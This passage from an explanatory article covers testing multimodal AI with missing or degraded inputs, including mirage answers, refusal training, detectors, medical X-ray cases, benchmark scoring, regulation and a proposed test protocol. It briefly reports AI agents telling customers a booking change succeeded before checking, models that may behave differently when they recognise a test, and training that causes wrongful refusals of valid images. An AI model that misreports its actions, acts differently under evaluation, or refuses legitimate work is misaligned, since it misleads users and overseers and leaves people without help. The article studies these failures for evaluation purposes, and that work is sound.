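The last row shows generic refusal training, in which the model learned to decline questions that could not be answered from the correct image. The model produced more mirages after this training than before any training, probably because it could tell from the wording which questions to refuse and never had to check the image. Training with black images also taught the model a narrow rule, to decline when the image was black. It declined every question about a black image but answered almost every question about a wrong one.

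Wrong images chosen at random worked about as well as carefully matched ones. The image-matching stage added little on these questions, where the mirage rate was 6.1% with the second stage alone and 6.0% with both stages. The benefit carried over to new material. Leaving a subject area out of training barely changed the average mirage rate there (9.0%, compared with 8.5%), and on a separate benchmark, MMStar, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy. But the team expects the method to work mainly on the kinds of bad input used in training.

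### Checking the image before releasing an answer

A developer who cannot retrain a model can decide which of its answers to release. In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when a score passes a threshold. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. If it answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 8 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its risk is 10%. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk.

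The usual score is the model's own confidence, but the OMD-Bench results showed that this is a poor guide to missing evidence. Miah and colleagues therefore score the input instead. They pass the image and the question through CLIP and measure how closely the most relevant image patches match the question at each layer. The match tends to grow in the later layers when the image is suitable and stays fairly flat when it is unrelated. A fuller version of the method also checks for blank images and asks the answering model to classify the image.

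Across 14 answering models, the simple score let through unusable images in 7.5% of all cases, and the fuller version did so in 5.9% to 7.2%. Because a quarter of the cases had the correct image, this means 10% of the unusable images got past the simple score and 8% to 10% got past the fuller version. The whole check adds about 6% to the response time. CLIP's final match between image and question separated good pairs from bad ones slightly better than the combined score did, so tracking the layers contributed less than one would expect from the design.

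Stricter thresholds withhold many good answers. When the fuller version held back the 20% of cases with the lowest scores, mirages, by a separate measure, fell from 24–28% to 13–17%, but the system answered only 50–63% of the questions that had the right image.

Ahmed and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Miah's, compared their trained model with such detectors. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best detectors matched the trained model on mirages, with similar or higher refusal rates. On valid images, though, the trained model got 45.4% right, while the original model got 38.4% right with one detector in front of it and 40.2% with another. A detector can only discard answers, while training can also improve them. However, detectors work with commercial models whose parameters outsiders cannot change.

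*Mirage Probes* looks inside the model for signs that an answer does not depend on the image. An answer given with the image counted as a mirage if the model gave nearly the same answer without it, but not if the model had said that it could not answer without the image. Linear probes then tried to predict these labels from the model's internal signals while the image was present. On closely matched pairs of questions, probes on the model's main internal pathway were right 57% to 75% of the time, which is above chance, and did better than a classifier that saw only the wording of the answers.

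Probes that used the difference between the signals with and without the image reached 71% to 97%. These figures are less impressive than they look because the labels came from comparing the same two runs. Ahmed and colleagues ran the released code as a detector and got a mirage rate of 13.1%, compared with 6.4% for their trained model.

The study's more useful contribution is a hypothesis that mirages come in two forms. The model either answers from the text and ignores the image, or forms an internal picture that nobody supplied and answers from that. The evidence is that the probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose short radiology questions reveal little about the answer, and less well where the text often suggests the answer. Removing questions that hint at their answers from the training data might reduce the first form but would not affect the second. The study did not alter the signals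 to see whether the answers changed, so the distinction is still unproven.

### Another patient's X-ray

In all 15 runs of the decline training, wrong images of the same kind remained the hardest. Averaged over Qwen's four runs, the mirage rate fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images and from 23.7% to 3.5% on wrong images of another kind, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind. A model can reject a black square or a shop sign without reading the question closely. Another patient's chest X-ray has the expected ribs and shades of grey and usually the same markings, so only details of that particular image can show the mismatch. Miah and colleagues found that their CLIP score did no better than chance at detecting such mismatches on one set of chest X-ray questions (AUC 0.497). People also struggle with these images, and two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 replies to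 them.

Sometimes a system cannot tell from the image and question that the image is the wrong one. If someone files Mr Smith's X-ray under Mr Jones's name and a doctor asks whether there is fluid around the lungs, the system can answer from the image, but the answer will describe Mr Smith. Training on images and questions cannot teach it to catch this, because the two are consistent. The system would have to compare the patient's name and the date with the file's records, or compare the image with earlier scans of the same person. Training a model to refuse in such cases may instead teach it to refuse valid images. In the decline-training experiments, adding wrong images caused refusals of valid ones, but adding black images did not.

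### Saying what is missing

Hospital data are often incomplete, and software can hide this by filling the gaps. Hou, Moraros and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Resilient Medical Multimodal AI* that clinical systems should instead tell the doctor what is missing and how uncertain the result is. A confident prediction based on inferred data looks the same as one based on a real scan, so the doctor has no reason to order the missing scan.

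Filling in missing data can also make predictions worse. Zheng and colleagues used a generative model to reconstruct missing parts of electrocardiograms. This raised AUC slightly, by up to 0.038, when a stretch of one lead's recording was missing. But when the whole lead was missing, it lowered AUC by 0.006 to 0.028 compared with leaving the lead blank. The generator used only the rest of the same lead, so it had no input when the whole lead was missing. A generator that used the other leads might do better.

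A system that degrades openly can still estimate what is missing, provided that it marks the estimate as one. Hou and colleagues give their network a flag for each input, 1 if it is present and 0 if not, and a learned placeholder for missing inputs. On 1,679 patients with colorectal cancer, they measured how often the model correctly predicted which of two patients would survive longer. The full model scored 0.812, compared with 0.768 without the flags and 0.711 with zeros in place of the learned placeholder. They propose sending cases with high uncertainty to a slower model that generates the missing scan, with the threshold set so that 5% of patients with complete data would go there too. They have not yet tested this routing, and they expect it to fail when nearly every input is missing, in which case they say the system should abstain.

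## Whether degraded-condition tests should be standard

A hospital can't tell whether software will report a missing scan or invent one unless somebody has tested the software with the scan missing. Asadi and colleagues want every evaluation of a multimodal model to include such a test. The tester would remove each input in turn and report how much the score changes, along with the ordinary accuracy.

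Supporters of making these tests standard argue mainly that users can't see the failure. An image may fail to upload, or one program in a chain may drop it before calling the next. The model then describes an image it never received, and the next program or a doctor may treat the description as a finding. Ordinary benchmarks can't expose this because they include the image with every question.

### Precedents in engineering

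Engineers call the deliberate creation of failures *fault injection*. According to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), it has become a standard way to test systems that people depend on, because many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Netflix extended the idea with its Simian Army, tools that cause failures in systems while customers are using them.

Most tests of AI agents do not include degraded conditions. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists six earlier benchmarks for agents that use software tools; five inject no faults, and one has only partial fault injection. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) also points out that most such benchmarks measure success assuming that every tool responds correctly and on time.

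The car industry has written the practice into standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics malfunction, such as a dead camera. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the sensors or software aren't good enough for the situation, such as a working camera facing a low sun. Under ISO 21448, engineers identify the conditions that could defeat a sensor, verify the sensing, and set a limit on the remaining risk. Its remedies include restricting what the system may do and handing control back to the driver.

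These standards are a good precedent for the method, but they don't require anyone to use it. NHTSA describes ISO 26262 as voluntary. NHTSA asked Tesla how far its cameras can see in fog and glare only after the agency began investigating crashes.

Degraded-condition tests are also more necessary for language models than for conventional software. A program that can't find a file it needs usually stops with an error message, whereas a language model can always produce a fluent answer.

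Removal tests take little extra work or computation when a developer already has the questions and a way to score the answers. Leaving out one input at a time takes m + 1 runs for a model with m inputs. A model that receives an X-ray, an earlier X-ray, a referral note and blood results needs five runs, whereas testing every combination would take 2⁴ = 16. The other tests in this field are more demanding. Conflict images need careful construction, human baselines take people's time, and retraining a network on altered data can take hundreds of runs.

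### The case against

Nobody can test every way an input can go wrong. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that simulates 94 sensor faults: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Picking one fault for each kind of sensor gives 41 × 27 × 26 = 28,782 combinations, not counting variations in severity, road or traffic.

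Under ISO 21448, engineers test known scenarios, estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones, and compare both with criteria they set beforehand. A developer of an AI model can likewise start with failures that have already happened, then add those that are likely or would do the most harm. Passing these tests still shows only how the model handles the conditions tested. Possenti and colleagues make the list of failures more manageable by sorting faults by cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these.

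Critics also complain that many degradations are unrealistic. Some of the toolkit's routines imitate the effect of a fault, such as water inside a sensor, without modelling its physics, and robustness to artificial noise does not reliably predict robustness in the field. Artificial images can still reveal which cue a classifier uses, provided that the tester controls for how unusual they look. But predicting how a system will behave in use requires testing it with failures like those its users will meet.

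Tests that remove a whole input are usually realistic, since they can reproduce a failed upload exactly. Examples of other faults are harder to collect. Possenti and colleagues note that public driving datasets for bad conditions mostly cover weather, with few examples of broken, misaligned or badly timed sensors. For those faults, simulation may be the only way to test.

A test can also penalise a system for using a legitimate cue, such as a patient's history. As with the cow's background, the best way to avoid this is to write down beforehand what the system should do without the cue. If the history is informative but unnecessary, the system should reach the same findings without it, perhaps with less confidence in the diagnosis. If the answer depends on the history, the system should ask for it.

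Even then, the tester has to check what the system knew when it acted. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave false information to AI agents that handle retail orders and airline bookings. In one kind of fault, a tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it hadn't. The agent could discover this by looking up the reservation, but some agents told the customer that the change had gone through before checking.

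In 44 of 1,191 runs with a fault, the agent relied on the false information and evidence against it appeared at some point. That evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs, and afterwards in the other 27. Counting all 44 as cases of ignoring the evidence would therefore be wrong for 61% of them. The agents in those 27 runs may still deserve criticism for not checking, but that is a different failure and needs a different remedy.

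Published tests lose value because developers train on them, deliberately or by collecting text from the web. MMMU-Pro's designers, for example, filtered out questions that text-only models could answer, but Asadi and colleagues found that three frontier models still answered between 45% and 50% of its questions without the images. They recommend benchmarks that are private or change regularly.

Outsiders can't check a private test for mistakes, so a trusted body has to hold it. Training a model on the test items is different from training it to handle the situation they test. A developer who teaches a model to notice missing images has done what the test was meant to encourage. But that training can be too narrow, as when training on black images taught a model to decline black images but accept wrong ones. A private set should therefore include kinds of degradation that the public set lacks,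 as well as new examples of the kinds it has. The private cases should also resemble ordinary use, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

The scoring can reward the wrong behaviour too, as when GPT-4o got the lowest score on unanswerable questions because it often refused them. Deducting marks for wrong answers, as Spain's medical exam does, is a partial remedy. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses c and declining earns 0, then answering with a probability p of being right earns

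p − (1 − p)c

on average. This is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, guessing always pays. A penalty of 1/4 makes answering worthwhile above 20%, which removes the benefit of blind guessing among five options, while a penalty of 9 makes it worthwhile only above 90%.

When a test removes a cue needed to answer, a penalty for wrong answers that only cancels random guessing isn't enough. GPT-5 answered 37.7% of the 175 image-dependent questions correctly without their images. If it answered all of them, it would earn 0.377 − 0.623/4 = 0.22 per question, while a model that declined every question would earn nothing. When nobody could know the answer from what remains, the tester should count any definite answer as a failure, even if it is correct. The tester also has to report how often the model declines intact questions, because otherwise a model that always refuses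 would look perfect.

### Why a new dataset is a poor substitute

Many researchers look for shortcuts more simply, by testing a model on a dataset from another source. A model that learned the quirks of its training data should do badly there. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, checked whether this works for models that answer questions by picking out a passage of text.

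They ranked models trained on SQuAD, a popular question-answering dataset, in two ways. One ranking used accuracy on each of five other datasets that researchers commonly use to test generalisation. The other used reliance on five known shortcuts, such as favouring text close to words from the question. To measure reliance on each shortcut, the team split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and measured how much accuracy fell from the first group to the second.

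They compared the rankings with *Kendall's τ*. If C is the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they order half of the pairs differently. The table also shows how much a model relied on the same shortcuts when the team trained it on each dataset instead.

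| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Fall in accuracy without the shortcuts, after training on this dataset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| SQuAD (the ordinary test) | 0.70 | 3.2 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2 |

(The paper also gives slightly lower agreement figures for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA, 0.81 and 0.76.)

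The ordinary SQuAD test disagreed with the shortcut ranking on about 15% of pairs of models, compared with 38% for SearchQA and 46% for NaturalQuestions. Those two datasets were worse at exposing reliance on shortcuts than the test they were supposed to improve on. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that depended 23% more on shortcuts than the best available model. NewsQA agreed well with the overall ranking, so a good average correlation doesn't guarantee that the top-scoring model is the one that depends least on shortcuts.

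Štefánik and colleagues attribute part of the problem to shortcuts that the datasets share. Relying on such a shortcut doesn't hurt a model's performance on the new dataset, and may even improve it. This can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA both relied heavily on the shortcuts, yet TriviaQA was the best of the six datasets for evaluation and SearchQA was the second worst. They suspect that the unusual text formats of SearchQA and NaturalQuestions also matter, since a model can fail there just because it has never seen the format.

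The study covers one kind of task and only five shortcuts, and its shortcut ranking can't account for shortcuts that nobody has identified. Its result still favours tests that change a known cue over tests that change the whole dataset without controlling what happens to the cue.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Its robustness rule, Article 15, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The rule also covers inputs that attackers design to cause mistakes, but it doesn't name missing or degraded inputs.

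A failed upload would plausibly count as a fault. A shortcut is harder to fit into that wording, because nothing has broken when a network recognises a collapsed lung by its chest drain. The general duty to reach an appropriate level of accuracy might cover it. *Article 15*, a compliance guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists reports of robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions" among the ways to demonstrate compliance. The institute's interpretation doesn't bind regulators.

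Technical standards could settle the details, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the delay as one reason for amending the Act, and it postpones the high-risk duties. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

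Robot arms will follow a slightly different route because the amendment removed machinery from the list of products to which the Act applies most directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, also by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stayed on the list in July, although the Commission had proposed moving them too, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025).

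The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft of non-binding recommendations. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that the FDA asks manufacturers to describe a model's inputs, including the criteria or algorithms for quality control. These criteria determine which images the software accepts, but describing them doesn't show what the model does with a bad image that gets past them.

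The FDA has since turned to generative AI, publishing a discussion paper in August 2026 on medical devices that use it. The paper describes an assessment modelled on the training of doctors, in which developers would first test a device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) does not include missing inputs among its key points, and the FDA's paper sets no requirements. A removal test could easily be added to benchmarks of this kind. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has also put AI on its list of guidance priorities for the fiscal year that began in October.

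The voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to demonstrate that a system can fail safely, "particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". A model asked about an X-ray it hasn't been given is operating beyond those limits, so the wording covers this case without mentioning it.

Developers can publish results from degraded-condition tests without waiting for a rule. OpenAI did so with GPT-5 when it published results for chart questions with the charts removed. A shared protocol would make such results easier to compare between developers.

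### A minimal protocol

The objections suggest six steps:

1. List the cues that the system could use, including whole inputs, features that tend to accompany the answer, and signs that it is being tested.
2. Write down the expected behaviour without each cue. The system might have to give the same answer, give a less certain one, or decline.
3. Choose the change. Remove whole inputs, suppress single features, and set up a conflict wherever the cue and the core evidence can disagree.
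4. Give the same altered cases to people who know the task.
5. Count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, on intact cases as well as altered ones.
6. Keep some cases private, including at least one kind of degradation that the public cases lack.

Suppose a hospital is considering an assistant that answers doctors' questions about a chest X-ray and a referral note. The table shows one possible plan for testing it.

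| Cue or input | What the tester does | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The X-ray | Makes the upload fail | Reports that no X-ray arrived and asks for it |
| The X-ray | Sends one with another patient's name and date | Points out the mismatch |
| The lungs | Hides them with a box, and hides an equal area elsewhere as a control | Declines to describe the lungs, but answers as before in the control |
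| Image quality | Blurs or darkens the image in steps | Warns that the image is poor before its accuracy collapses |
| The referral note | Removes it | Reports the same findings |
| The referral note | Pairs a note that suspects pneumonia with a clear X-ray | Reports no sign of pneumonia |
| A chest drain | Uses collapsed lungs without a drain, and drains in lungs that have re-expanded | Reports the state of the lung in both |
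| Hospital markings | Covers them, and adds X-rays from another hospital | Reports the same findings when the markings are covered, and stays about as accurate on the other hospital's X-rays |

The chest-drain test needs no image editing, because a hospital's archive should contain cases with and without a drain. Using these avoids doubt about whether the model is reacting to signs of editing rather than to the missing drain. If the assistant doesn't receive the patient's name and date, other software has to catch the mismatch, and the test should cover the assistant and that software together.

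Several radiologists should read the blurred and masked images without knowing the diagnoses. If they can still see the fluid around a lung in a blurred image, the assistant should find it too. If most say the image is unreadable, a refusal is the right answer, and a confident diagnosis counts as a failure even when it matches the patient's record. When the radiologists disagree, the tester should report the case separately, since neither an answer nor a refusal is clearly wrong.

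The number of tests needed depends on how many failures the hospital will accept. Suppose doctors send 200 requests a day, or 73,000 a year, and one in 500 is missing its X-ray. That makes 146 requests a year without an X-ray. If the assistant passes 300 such tests without inventing a finding, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of invented findings is below about 1%, which would still allow one or two invented reports a year. To be equally confident of at most one invented report in ten years, it would need about 4,400 tests without a failure. These tests are fairly easy to produce because they need only varied questions and notes, not images, although people have to check a sample of the automatic scoring.

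Refusals need a limit as well. Each percentage point of wrongful refusals on good X-rays would affect about 730 requests a year, and doctors who get too many may stop using the assistant or learn to rephrase questions until it answers. The hospital should set both limits before it sees any results, as car engineers do for residual risk.

The private cases could come from the hospital's own archive, with patients' identities removed and some recent X-rays added each year. The tester should run them through the software doctors will use, since the same model may detect a missing image in one interface but not in another. The hospital should repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model, because two versions with the same accuracy on ordinary cases can rely on different cues.
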